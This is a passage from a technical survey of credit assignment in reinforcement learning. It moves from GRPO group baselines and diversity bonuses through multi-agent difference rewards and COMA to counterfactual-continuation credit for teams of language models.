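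The numbers are right, but hard prompts lose nothing relative to easy ones. In mixed groups, 17.6% of answers are right, compared with 10% overall. Right answers in these groups have a combined weight of 0.176 × 0.79 ≈ 0.138, which is more than the 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 that the exact value function would give. Only 57% of groups are mixed, and the others contribute nothing, so the overall weight is about 0.079. This is 7/8 of 0.09, and the same factor of $(K-1)/K$ applies to every prompt.

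Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group mean is unbiased when the average includes the uniform groups. Their remedy, HA-DW, tracks the model's recent success rate. It strengthens the advantages of right answers to prompts on which the model succeeds less often than this rate, and the penalties for wrong answers to prompts on which it succeeds more often. Adding HA-DW to GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%. Since subtracting the group mean had introduced no bias to correct, the gain more likely comes from the new weighting, which changes the objective.

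### Skipping uniform groups or replacing them

An algorithm can skip uniform groups without changing the expected update. If it replaces them, the effect depends on what it replaces them with.

| Treatment | Effect on the expected update |
|---|---|
| Leave uniform groups in the batch | None |
| Replace them with other prompts, chosen at random | Larger by the same factor for every prompt |
| Sample the same prompt again until its group is mixed | More weight on very hard and very easy prompts |
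| Choose prompts with success rates near 50% in advance | Less weight on very hard and very easy prompts |

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a popular variant of GRPO, samples extra prompts and keeps only those with mixed groups. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, prove that this filtering rescales the expected update without changing the objective. A prompt with a 10% success rate passes the filter only 57% of the time, but when it passes, its average update is 1/0.57 times what it would be without the filter, so the two effects cancel. The filter ensures that every prompt in the batch contributes to the update, and it keeps the steps from shrinking as uniform groups become more common. However, the discarded answers take time to generate.

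This cancellation fails if the algorithm resamples a prompt until it gets a mixed group. The prompt then always contributes an update, and its average update is larger because only mixed groups count. If the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected update in groups of 8 is 1.54 times the true gradient for a prompt the model solves 10% of the time, and 0.88 times for one it solves 50% of the time. Using only mixed groups in this way therefore gives the hard prompt too much weight.

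Choosing prompts in advance avoids generating useless answers, but it also changes the objective. Okonkwo and colleagues show that if the probability of selecting a prompt depends on its success rate, the prompt's contribution to the objective is multiplied by that probability. When selection strongly favours prompts near a 50% success rate, training approximately maximises the *number* of prompts that the model solves more than half of the time. Improving the model's reliability on a prompt it already solves 90% of the time then adds little to the objective.

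Kim and colleagues change the starting point instead. They collect rare failures on problems that the model almost always solves, cut each failed answer off partway, and have the model continue from there. They choose the cut so that about half of the continuations succeed, so nearly every group contains both successes and failures. Each continuation is scored against other attempts to recover from the same bad start, so training rewards recovery from mistakes that the model seldom makes.

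They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already solved 82.6% of its training problems. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 40.6% at the start and 40.9% after ordinary training on all 7,500 problems. Training on failed beginnings from 2,147 of these problems raised accuracy to 44.5%, slightly more than training on the same number of new problems of medium difficulty (44.0%). The model became better at recovering from wrong partial solutions but benefited less than the other models from a correct one.

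### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so researchers have begun to reward variety within a group. DARLING, for instance, multiplies an answer's quality by its average difference in meaning from the other answers. Other methods subtract a penalty when two answers agree. Each answer then affects the rewards of the others in its group, so the baseline, which is the mean of the group's rewards, depends on the answer it is used to evaluate.

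Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out the consequences for any reward that treats the other answers symmetrically. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward that answer $y$ can expect, and let $\text{ext}(y)$ be the total reward that the other $K-1$ answers can expect when $y$ is in the group. If the objective $J$ is the group's average reward, then

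$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y))\,g\big],$$

whereas the expected update of GRPO and RLOO is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{K-1}\,\text{ext}(y)\Big)\,g\Big].$$

The true gradient weights an answer's effect on its groupmates by $+1$, while GRPO weights it by $-1/(K-1)$. The proof has four steps.

1. Each answer helps to determine all $K$ rewards, so in the true gradient its $g$ is multiplied by the group's total reward.
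2. For a given answer $y$, this total averages $\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y)$.
3. RLOO multiplies $g$ by the answer's reward minus the mean of the others, which averages $\text{own}(y) - \text{ext}(y)/(K-1)$. GRPO's advantage is the same up to a constant factor.
4. With ordinary rewards, an answer has no effect on the others and $\text{ext}$ is a constant. A constant times $g$ averages to zero, and the two formulas agree.

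The minus sign appears because an answer that raises its groupmates' rewards also raises its own baseline, so training discourages the contribution that the bonus should encourage. Gao and colleagues call this a tournament, since an answer gains by lowering the others' rewards. Larger groups bring the weight closer to 0 but never make it positive.

With groups of two, the weight is −1 and the bonus cancels out. In the three-answer example, A, B and C earn 1, 0.7 and 0. Suppose each answer gets a bonus of 1 if the other answer in its group is different. A group with A and B then earns 2 and 1.7, and a group with two copies of A earns 1 and 1. RLOO's advantages are 0.3 and −0.3 in the first group and zero in the second, the same as they would be with no bonus or with a bonus of any other size.

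Gao and colleagues derive a formula for the policy that training settles on with this kind of bonus. The table applies the formula to the example. In larger groups, the bonus is the share of the other answers that differ from the one being scored.

| Method | A | B | C | Average reward, including bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO or RLOO, groups of 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GRPO or RLOO, groups of 4 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0 | 1.316 |
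| GRPO or RLOO, groups of 8 | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0 | 1.341 |
| Any baseline independent of the group | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
| True gradient | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.365 |

Subtracting the group mean is worse here than subtracting nothing. The loss of reward is small for groups of 4 or more, but the trained policy stops giving C, which the best policy gives 5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues argue that if a designer does not want to credit an answer for its effect on the others, the right weight is 0, and that nobody would intend a negative weight. They add that most of the methods they examined report results for whole sets of answers, such as the chance that at least one of several attempts is right, which suggests that their designers wanted a weight of +1.

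### Comparing the group with and without an answer

Their correction, Team-GRPO, replaces the comparison between an answer and its groupmates with a comparison between two groups. Let $R(\mathcal{G})$ be the total reward of the group, and $R(\mathcal{G}\setminus y_k)$ the total that the other answers would earn if they were the whole group. The advantage of answer $y_k$ is

$$A_k = R(\mathcal{G}) - \frac{K}{K-1}\,R(\mathcal{G}\setminus y_k).$$

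The factor $K/(K-1)$ makes up for the missing member. The first term gives the true gradient, by steps 1 and 2 of the proof. The second doesn't depend on $y_k$, so it is a legitimate baseline and drops out on average. (This is a form of difference reward, an older idea from research on teams of agents.)

In a group of A, A and B with the same bonus, each A differs from one of its two groupmates and earns 1.5, while B differs from both and earns 1.7, for a total of 4.7. Without B, the two As would earn 1 each, so B's advantage is 4.7 − (3/2) × 2 = 1.7. Without one of the As, the remaining A and B would earn 2 and 1.7, so the removed A's advantage is 4.7 − (3/2) × 3.7 = −0.85. RLOO would give B an advantage of only 0.2 and each A −0.1.

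When the bonus depends only on how different two answers are, recomputing the total requires no new calls to a model, because the algorithm already has the difference between every pair. If a judge scores the whole set at once, Team-GRPO needs $K$ extra judgements. Groups of two need special treatment because removing one answer leaves no pair to compare. For these groups, Gao and colleagues use a baseline estimated from the other answer and the rest of the batch. In exact calculations for one policy, Team-GRPO's variance was between 1.1 and 2.1 times RLOO's for groups of 4 or more, after adjusting for step size. Using more prompts per update reduces this variance but doesn't correct GRPO's wrong direction.

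If a bonus is the same for both members of a pair, multiplying it by $2(K-1)/(K-2)$ makes RLOO give exactly the Team-GRPO advantages. The multiplier is 3 for groups of 4 and 7/3 for groups of 8, but no multiplier works for groups of 2. Scaling the bonus generally fails for rewards that multiply quality by difference, such as DARLING's, because a pair then affects its two members unequally. In simulations of such rewards, the best bonus that Gao and colleagues found for GRPO reached 11% of Team-GRPO's objective in groups of 2, 89% in groups of 4 and 96% in groups of 8.

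### Tests on a language model

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3.5-9B. They first had the model choose among four options, with fixed rewards and a bonus for variety, so that they could read its exact probabilities. In all 12 runs for which they had a formula, the trained probabilities were close to the prediction, with absolute errors summing to at most 0.018 across the four options.

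A more realistic test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in different countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so its answers should vary as much as the population's do. An answer's reward was twice the share of respondents who chose it, minus the fraction of the other samples that agreed with it. In groups of two, the agreement penalty is the same for both samples and cancels. Only the popularity of each answer is left, so the theory predicts that GRPO will settle on the majority view.

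The table shows the error on 510 new questions after 200 steps of training. The error is the squared distance between the model's answer probabilities and the real distribution. The untrained model's error was 0.20.

| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the model much worse than it was before training. On about 97% of the test items, at least nine in ten of the trained model's samples gave the same answer. A baseline that ignored the group reached an error of 0.13, between the errors of the two methods, as the theorem predicts. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help GRPO. Its error was then 0.51 for groups of two and 0.21 for groups of four.

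The last test used open-ended prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark for variety, and a reward that multiplied quality by difference. The untrained model gave an average of 4.33 distinct answers in ten attempts at a prompt. After training with groups of two, the average was 2.65 for GRPO and 4.56 for Team-GRPO. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. With groups of eight, the gap was smaller, with averages of 3.51 for GRPO and 4.55 for Team-GRPO.

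However, GRPO produced better single answers. With groups of two, the average quality score of the first sample rose from 7.58 to 9.04 with GRPO and to 8.51 with Team-GRPO. The theorem implies this, because GRPO's advantage in a group of two always favours the higher-quality answer, and the difference between the answers only strengthens the push. Increasing the weight on variety therefore pushes the model harder towards its best answer. In the experiments, raising that weight from 1 to 2 reduced the number of distinct answers from 3.19 to 2.65.

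## Several agents: replacing one agent's action while the others stay fixed

Team-GRPO credits an answer with the group's reward minus the reward the group would get without that answer. This comparison comes from research on teams of agents, such as routers in a network or units in a battle game, that act at the same time and all receive the same reward.

In a hypothetical team of 101 agents, each agent chooses between a useful action, which adds 1 to the team's reward, and a useless one, which adds nothing. Each initially picks the two actions with equal probability, so the expected reward is 50.5. If this is the baseline, an agent that chose the useful action gets a positive advantage only if the other 100 agents add at least 50. Their total has a standard deviation of 5, five times what the agent contributed, so 46% of the time the update makes the useful action less probable.

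The expected update is still correct. But if each agent has a single logit, the true gradient for that logit is 0.25, while single-sample updates have a standard deviation of 2.5. Averaging 100 samples only reduces the typical error to the size of the gradient.

### Difference rewards

A *difference reward* removes the part of the team's reward that an agent did not influence. Write $G$ for the team's reward, $a_i$ for agent $i$'s action and $a_{-i}$ for the actions of all the others. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, use a version that replaces the agent's action with a fixed default action $c_i$:

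$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

The *wonderful life utility* is named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never been born. If the useless action is the default, an agent in the team of 101 gets 1 for the useful action and 0 for the useless one, whatever the others do.

The *aristocrat utility* replaces the fixed default with an average over the agent's own choices:

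$$AU_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\, G(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

An agent can't raise either reward at the team's expense. The proof is short:

1. Both rewards have the form $G(a_i, a_{-i}) - f(a_{-i})$, where $f$ does not depend on the agent's action. (For the aristocrat utility, this treats the probabilities $\pi_i$ as fixed.)
2. If agent $i$ switches to another action and the others do not, $f$ stays the same.
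3. The agent's reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the team's.

Wolpert and colleagues call a system *factored* if, whenever only one agent changes its action, its own reward and the team's move in the same direction. Giving every agent the full team reward also satisfies this definition, with $f = 0$, but removes none of the noise.

The guarantee covers changes by one agent at a time. If a door opens only when two agents push it and neither is pushing, each would earn nothing by pushing alone, so both may continue not to push.

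The proof also fails if other agents later react to what agent $i$ did, because $f$ then depends on $a_i$. Wolpert and colleagues deal with this by setting everything the agent's action affects, which they call its effect set, to fixed values. They do not simulate how events would have unfolded, so the wonderful life utility, despite its name, does not predict what would have happened without the agent. The resulting history may be impossible, but computing its reward requires only the reward function, the real history and a list of what the agent affected.

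### The bar experiments

Wolpert and colleagues tested these rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard puzzle about crowding. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $x$ visitors is worth $x e^{-x/6}$ to the team. This value peaks at six visitors a night, or 42 a week, so there are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold. Each agent estimates the reward for each night from its own past visits and favours the nights with high estimates. The agents learn from estimated values rather than by policy-gradient training, but the credit problem is the same.

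The agents learned from one of three rewards. The table gives the team's average reward in a typical example after 2,000 weeks.

| What each agent receives | Team's reward |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its own night's value | 3.25 |
| The whole team's reward | 6.01 |
| The difference reward, with staying away as the default | 13.05 |

Rewarding each agent with an equal share of its night's value works badly. On a night with $x$ visitors, each share is $e^{-x/6}$, which is always positive and is larger on emptier nights, so the agents spread out evenly, with 24 on each night. Each agent then receives about 0.018, although its presence lowers the night's value by about 0.058. Its difference reward, by contrast, would be about −0.058.

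With difference rewards, six agents came on each of six nights and the other 132 crowded into the seventh, which is the best arrangement for the team. An agent in the crowd could collect a share of 0.31 by moving to a night with six visitors, but its difference reward would fall from almost exactly 0 to about −0.03.

Agents given the full team reward reached the same optimum, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. In a variant where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. Difference rewards also required less information, since an agent only needed to know the attendance on its own night.

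Selfish rewards cause similar problems in data networks. Wolpert and Tumer (2002) found in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* that costs per packet were up to 32% higher when each router minimised the cost of its own packets than when routers learned from rewards aligned with the whole network's reward.

### Choosing the default action

The choice of default action changes how much credit an agent gets, but not which of its actions gets the most. Suppose an agent on a delivery team can carry, search or wait. With the other agents' actions fixed, the team would earn 8 if it carries, 5 if it searches and 6 if it waits. The agent carries half of the time and searches or waits a quarter of the time each, so the team earns 6.75 on average.

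| Agent's action | Team reward | Credit, default is waiting | Credit, default is searching | Credit against its own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Search | 5 | −1 | 0 | −1.75 |
| Wait | 6 | 0 | 1 | −0.75 |

The credit for waiting is 0, 1 or −0.75 depending on the comparison, but carrying scores 2 more than waiting in every column. If the other agents add 20 to the team's reward whatever this agent does, the team-reward column rises by 20 and the three credit columns stay the same.

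In policy-gradient training, the choice of default action does not change the expected update, because the subtracted term is a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action. The choice does affect how noisy the update is, because some default actions cancel more of the other agents' influence.

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with 60 agents that each attended the bar one to six nights a week. They compared three defaults: staying away all week, attending every night, and an "average" action that attends each night fractionally, which no real agent could do. The average action did well in every version. Attending every night did badly when agents came only a few nights a week, but caught up at six nights, where it is close to what agents actually do. As the number of nights grew, performance declined slightly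 with the staying-away default and much more with the plain team reward.

The best default here was the one closest to the agent's usual behaviour, which is also the idea behind the aristocrat utility. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert tested the aristocrat utility on a different problem. Each agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the goal is for the errors of the chosen devices to average zero. The aristocrat utility gave the best results of the methods they tried, and with 1,000 devices it did up to twenty times better than a greedy search. As the number of devices grew, the wonderful life utility improved only about as fast as random choice.

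However, the aristocrat utility is circular. Wolpert and Tumer point out in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* that it depends on the probabilities of the agent's actions, so an agent that learns from it changes its own reward. If the agent stores a value for each action, its old and new values are then no longer comparable. In the delivery example, waiting earns a credit of 0.4 when the agent's average is 5.6, and carrying earns the same credit once the average has risen to 7.6. An agent that hasn't tried waiting since the average rose would rate the two equally, although carrying is better by 2. A fixed default avoids this problem, and Wolpert and Tumer often found it easier to use in practice.

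### COMA

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, brought the aristocrat utility's comparison into policy-gradient training. Their algorithm, COMA, trains the agents together but has each one act alone, using only its own history of observations and actions, $\tau_i$. During training, a *central critic* receives the state of the whole task and everyone's actions, and estimates the action value $Q(s, a)$ of the joint action $a$. Agent $i$'s advantage is

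$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid \tau_i)\, Q(s, (a_i', a_{-i})).$$

The second term is the baseline. It averages over what agent $i$ might have done and keeps everyone else's action as it was.

COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each action of the agent in question, so a single pass gives every action value in the formula. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs ten outputs, while a critic with one output per joint action would need 100,000. Computing a difference reward directly would require extra simulations, which are difficult to run in games like StarCraft.

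Foerster and colleagues explain that COMA avoids the circularity because its baseline contributes nothing to the expected gradient. The baseline changes with the policy, but COMA recomputes it at each update, and the agent never compares credits from different stages of training. The objective remains the team's return. The aristocrat utility could hardly serve as the objective, because its average over the agent's own choices is zero for every policy.

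The usual proof that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged still applies if the other agents' actions are treated as part of the situation. It requires the agents to choose independently, given their histories. If the second agent sees the first agent's action before choosing, its choice partly depends on that action, so the first agent's baseline can no longer hold that choice fixed.

The four questions about alternatives thus have definite answers in COMA. A fresh draw from one agent's own policy replaces that agent's current action. The state and the other agents' current actions stay the same. Afterwards, all agents follow their current policies, so the others may respond to the change from the next step onwards. The word "counterfactual" in COMA's name applies only to holding the other agents' simultaneous actions fixed, because the comparison averages over all later chance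 events, as any action value does.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles against the game's built-in opponent, with a separate agent controlling each unit. They cut each unit's field of view to its firing range, which also removed a built-in command that walks a unit to its target before it attacks. Under these limits, a simple hand-written strategy for five marines won 66% of its battles, down from 98%. All agents received the same reward, which was the damage they inflicted minus half the damage they took, plus bonuses for kills and for winning.

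The table shows win rates at the end of training, averaged over 35 runs per method. In the independent methods, each critic receives only one agent's observations.

| Method | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | 2 dragoons and 3 zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent critics, state values | 47% | 63% | 18% | 27% |
| Independent critics, action values | 56% | 58% | 57% | 19% |
| Central critic, state values | 83% | 67% | 65% | 36% |
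| Central critic, $Q - V$ | 83% | 71% | 76% | 39% |
| COMA | 87% | 81% | 82% | 47% |
| Hand-written strategy | 35% | 66% | 70% | 63% |

The $Q - V$ row is the closest test of the baseline, because that method also has a central action-value critic but subtracts an ordinary value function. COMA scored 4 to 10 points higher on every map, although the confidence intervals overlap on three of the four. Foerster and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the counterfactual baseline is crucial. But part of the gain may come from smaller estimation errors. The $Q - V$ method learns $Q$ and $V$ separately, so their errors add up, whereas COMA computes both terms of its advantage from one critic, so any error shared by all of an agent's actions cancels.

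### Two agents when one would have been enough

Suppose two agents can each press a button, and the team earns 1 if at least one of them does. Both press. If only one of them had pressed, the team would still have earned 1, so COMA gives each agent an advantage of zero, and neither gets credit for the team's success. Difference rewards give the same result for any default action.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the credit is for. It is a poor account of who brought about the success, since the team would have earned nothing without the two agents. If success instead needs both agents, and the default is doing nothing, each gets a difference reward of 1, and the credits add up to twice what the team earned. The credits need not sum to the total, because a difference reward measures the effect of one change.

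For learning, zero is correct, because neither agent could have improved the result on this occasion. The agents learn from the other occasions. If each presses half of the time, the four equally likely outcomes are:

| First agent | Second agent | Team reward | First agent's advantage | Second agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses | Presses | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Presses | Does not | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
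| Does not | Presses | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Does not | Does not | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

(An agent that does not press while the other does also gets zero.)

Each agent learns only when the other fails to press. If the agents press with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and have one logit each, the first agent's expected update is

$$p_1(1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

which is exactly the gradient of the team's success rate. It equals 0.125 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.009 when both are 0.9. Learning slows down as the agents become more reliable, but by then the team fails only 1% of the time.

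Zero credit is even useful if pressing carries a penalty. Suppose each press reduces the team's reward by 0.1, so the best outcome is 0.9, with exactly one agent pressing. If the credit for success were split equally, a second press would seem to be worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and both agents would keep pressing and receive a total of 0.8. COMA correctly values the second press at 0.1 less than not pressing. The last factor in the first agent's update becomes $0.9 - p_2$, so the agent learns to press less often when its partner presses more than 90% of the time. Under exact gradients, two agents with identical probabilities would settle at 0.9 each and receive 0.81 on average. But any small difference between them grows until one always presses and the other never does.

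### Noise that remains, and dependence on the critic

COMA removes the noise that comes from the other agents' simultaneous actions. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, calculate how large that noise can be. They compare an update that uses the joint action value with one that uses the agent's own action value, averaged over the other agents' possible actions. The first update has extra variance, which grows linearly with the number of agents and with the square of the advantages of their individual actions. In the team of useful and useless actions, this extra variance is $(n-1)/16$ for $n$ agents, or 6.25 for 101 agents. Making every contribution ten times as large would raise it from 6.25 to 625.

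Kuba and colleagues also show that COMA does not remove the noise from the agent's own exploration. With the others' actions held fixed, COMA's baseline is an ordinary single-agent value function, which does not minimize variance. If an agent in that team already takes the useful action 90% of the time, COMA's update has a variance of 0.0576, the same as in the earlier two-action example, where a different baseline reduced it to zero. Kuba and colleagues derive the minimum-variance baseline for each agent and report that an approximate version clearly improved both COMA and a multi-agent form of PPO on StarCraft and simulated robots.

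These results assume an exact critic. In practice, COMA uses its critic both to compute the baseline and to replace the return. Critic errors in the second use can bias the expected update, as with any bootstrapped critic. A critic that receives only the current state may also lack information it needs when agents see only part of the task, because their future actions depend on past observations that the state may not contain.

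### Strong results without a counterfactual baseline

Later experiments cast doubt on how much the counterfactual baseline matters in practice. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) trained teams with MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic receives information about the whole task and predicts an ordinary value function. MAPPO does not estimate what would have happened if one agent had acted differently, but its better version still reached a median win rate of at least 84% on each of the 23 StarCraft maps tested.

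On one of those maps, 27 marines fight 30, so each agent's signal contains noise from 26 teammates. MAPPO won 94% of its battles there with one form of critic input and 86% with another. With only local observations as critic input, it won 70%. QMix, a leading method that learns action values instead of following a policy gradient, won 39%. Yu and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark in which QMix clearly beat COMA.

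This shows that a team can learn these tasks without a separate comparison for each agent. The comparison may still be useful, because MAPPO also differs from COMA in how it limits its updates, reuses data and estimates advantages. Kuba and colleagues improved multi-agent PPO by adding a per-agent baseline, which suggests that the two approaches can be combined.

### A default action drawn from experience

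COMA's sum over actions does not carry over directly to continuous actions, such as a steering angle. Foerster and colleagues suggested averaging over a sample of actions instead. *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2026) proposes SAFE, a method that returns to a single default action but draws it at random from the agent's stored past actions. As training goes on, the stored actions come to reflect what the agent usually does, so nobody has to choose a default by hand. Huang argues that the critic will also have had more training in valuing such actions than in valuing arbitrary ones.

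Huang tested SAFE on simulated motorway driving, with three training runs per method. With three cars and two oncoming obstacles, the collision rate was 6.7% for SAFE, 99.3% for COMA and 99.8% for MAPPO. The comparison with COMA is weak evidence about the baseline, because COMA chose among five coarse manoeuvres, such as changing lanes, while SAFE set the steering angle directly. In a fairer test, where every method used continuous steering, SAFE still did better than a fixed default of driving straight ahead, the mean of 32 stored actions, and a continuous version of COMA.

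The theory does not explain these gaps. Huang claims that sampling actions to compute COMA's average biases the gradient. But if the sampled alternative is independent of the agent's real action, it leaves the expected update unchanged, even if the critic estimates its value badly. Huang's proof for SAFE relies on the same independence.

SAFE is also meant for deterministic policies, which output one action and improve by following the critic's slope with respect to that action. The baseline does not depend on the agent's action, so its slope is zero and it should drop out of every update, not just the average. All the defaults should therefore have performed alike. The differences may come from other parts of the training, such as gradients that pass through the other agents' actions in the shared network, or from chance across three runs.

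## Teams of language models: rerunning the alternative

COMA needs a critic because nobody can rewind a StarCraft battle to every decision and play it again with a different action. Teams of language models that communicate through text are easier to rewind. One model might write a plan, a second carry it out and a third check the result, each reading only the task and what the others have written. If the system saves this text, it can go back to any message, substitute another and let the rest of the team continue from there.

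Rerunning is also more necessary for these teams. COMA holds the teammates' simultaneous actions fixed, but when agents write in turn, a solution written for one plan is little evidence of what another plan would have led to. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) reports that when a different model took over a coding task partway through, 61% to 94% of the later commands differed from the original run, compared with 16% to 67% when the same model continued again. Replacing a single message is a smaller change than switching models, but the team still has to rewrite whatever comes after it.

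### How C3 compares messages

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, turn this into a training method called C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. It works as follows:

1. Run the team and save everything written before each message.
2. At one of these points, have the same agent write $n$ alternative messages from the same input.
3. For each message, let the remaining agents finish the run $c$ times, and average the final rewards to get $\hat Q_j$.
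4. Subtract the average for the other messages:

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\hat Q_k.$$

5. Use $\hat A_j$ as the advantage of every token in message $j$ in a PPO update.

Step 3 extends VinePPO's reruns to several agents, and step 4 uses a leave-one-out baseline. As a result, a message's credit equals its strict advantage on average, and C3 doesn't need a critic.

In the main experiments, a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor writes the solution that a program checks. C3 samples two plans and four solutions to each, so the same eight rewards serve to compare both the plans and the solutions. For example:

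| Plan | Rewards of its solutions | Plan's credit | Credit of a right solution | Credit of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −1/3 |

The Actor earns the most credit for solving the problem despite the poor plan, while the plan itself gets a negative credit.

C3 replaces an agent's message with a fresh one from the same agent and keeps all earlier text the same. The later agents then respond to the new message under their current policies. They also sample their words afresh, so C3's comparison is interventional, despite the word "counterfactual" in its name. TWICE, the method in *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026), instead uses the same random draws for each alternative. This can reduce the noise in a comparison, but according to Zhang's survey, it doesn't change the average difference between two alternatives.

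### When the record is the full state

C3's credits are correct on average only if restarting from the saved text is equivalent to restarting from the real situation. For every message $a$ under comparison, this requires

$$P(Y, R \mid \mathrm{do}(a), \text{record}) = P(Y, R \mid \mathrm{do}(a), \text{full state}),$$

where $Y$ stands for the later messages, $R$ is the final reward, and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the system inserts $a$ itself. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases:

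- **Recorded.** The record contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool outputs, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. The condition holds.
- **Resampled.** Something random is missing from the record, but the rerun draws it again from the correct distribution. The credits are noisier but still correct on average.
- **Hidden state.** Something else that matters is missing, and there is no guarantee.

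They treat a system as having hidden state unless someone can show that it belongs to one of the other two cases. Their own teams solve mathematics problems without tools, and each agent's input is only recorded text, so the condition holds by construction.

When agents change files or databases, a rerun can sometimes rebuild the missing state. Gonuguntla reran each coding agent's recorded commands in a fresh copy of its software environment. This reproduced the original situation exactly in 707 of 708 cases, judging by the commands' return codes.

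Hidden state is also easy to overlook. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when the tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the random number generator's current position, and restoring it removed every difference.

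C3 could safely draw new random numbers here, since that is the resampled case. Restarting every continuation from the same random seed would be a mistake, because the same tool failures could recur each time, and averaging over more continuations would not remove their effect.

Cutting a run in the middle of a message adds the noise that Zhang's survey warns about. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) compared feeding a partial answer back to a model with resuming the model's saved internal state. When the model's choice of token was close, feeding the text back changed the credit estimate 14 to 28 percentage points more often than resuming the saved state a second time did. C3 is less exposed to this noise because it cuts between messages, where the next agent would read the text from the beginning anyway.

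### How accurate the credits are

A credit estimate can be correct on average but too noisy to use. Chen and colleagues tested this with the Reasoner and Actor, both versions of Qwen3-4B. At each test point, C3 ranked four alternative plans using four continuations of each. They compared this ranking with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations per plan.

C3's rankings had an average correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two independent references with 16 continuations each had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the limit set by noise in the reference. A critic trained on C3's data from other problems reached 0.29, and it still scored below C3 when trained on up to four times as much data.

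This is strong evidence against that particular critic. The critic was a small text encoder, initially trained on 1,600 plans, and a larger model might do better. C3 also used 16 continuations at each test point, while the critic used none.

For longer teams, C3's credits can be much less reliable. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward between continuations of the same message, the noise in a credit has variance

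$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

This formula does not include the number of agents, and the measured noise was within 10% of the formula's value for teams that wrote between 2 and 10 messages per run. However, the true differences between messages did change. To measure reliability, Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each run's first message into two halves and correlated the rankings from the two halves.

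| Team | Messages per run | Variance of the messages' true values | Noise variance with 4 continuations | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner and Actor | 2 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Reasoner and Actor, two turns each | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
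| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so its alternative messages have nearly the same value. Estimating their credits as reliably as in the two-agent team would take roughly 100 continuations per message in each half, instead of 2. Learning to choose between such similar messages has little benefit, but the noisy credits still change the policy.

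### Training with C3

Chen and colleagues compared C3 with MAPPO, which uses a critic, and with MAGRPO, which compares whole runs and gives every message in a run the same advantage. They trained the Reasoner and Actor under two limits on message length. Each method produced eight final answers per problem.

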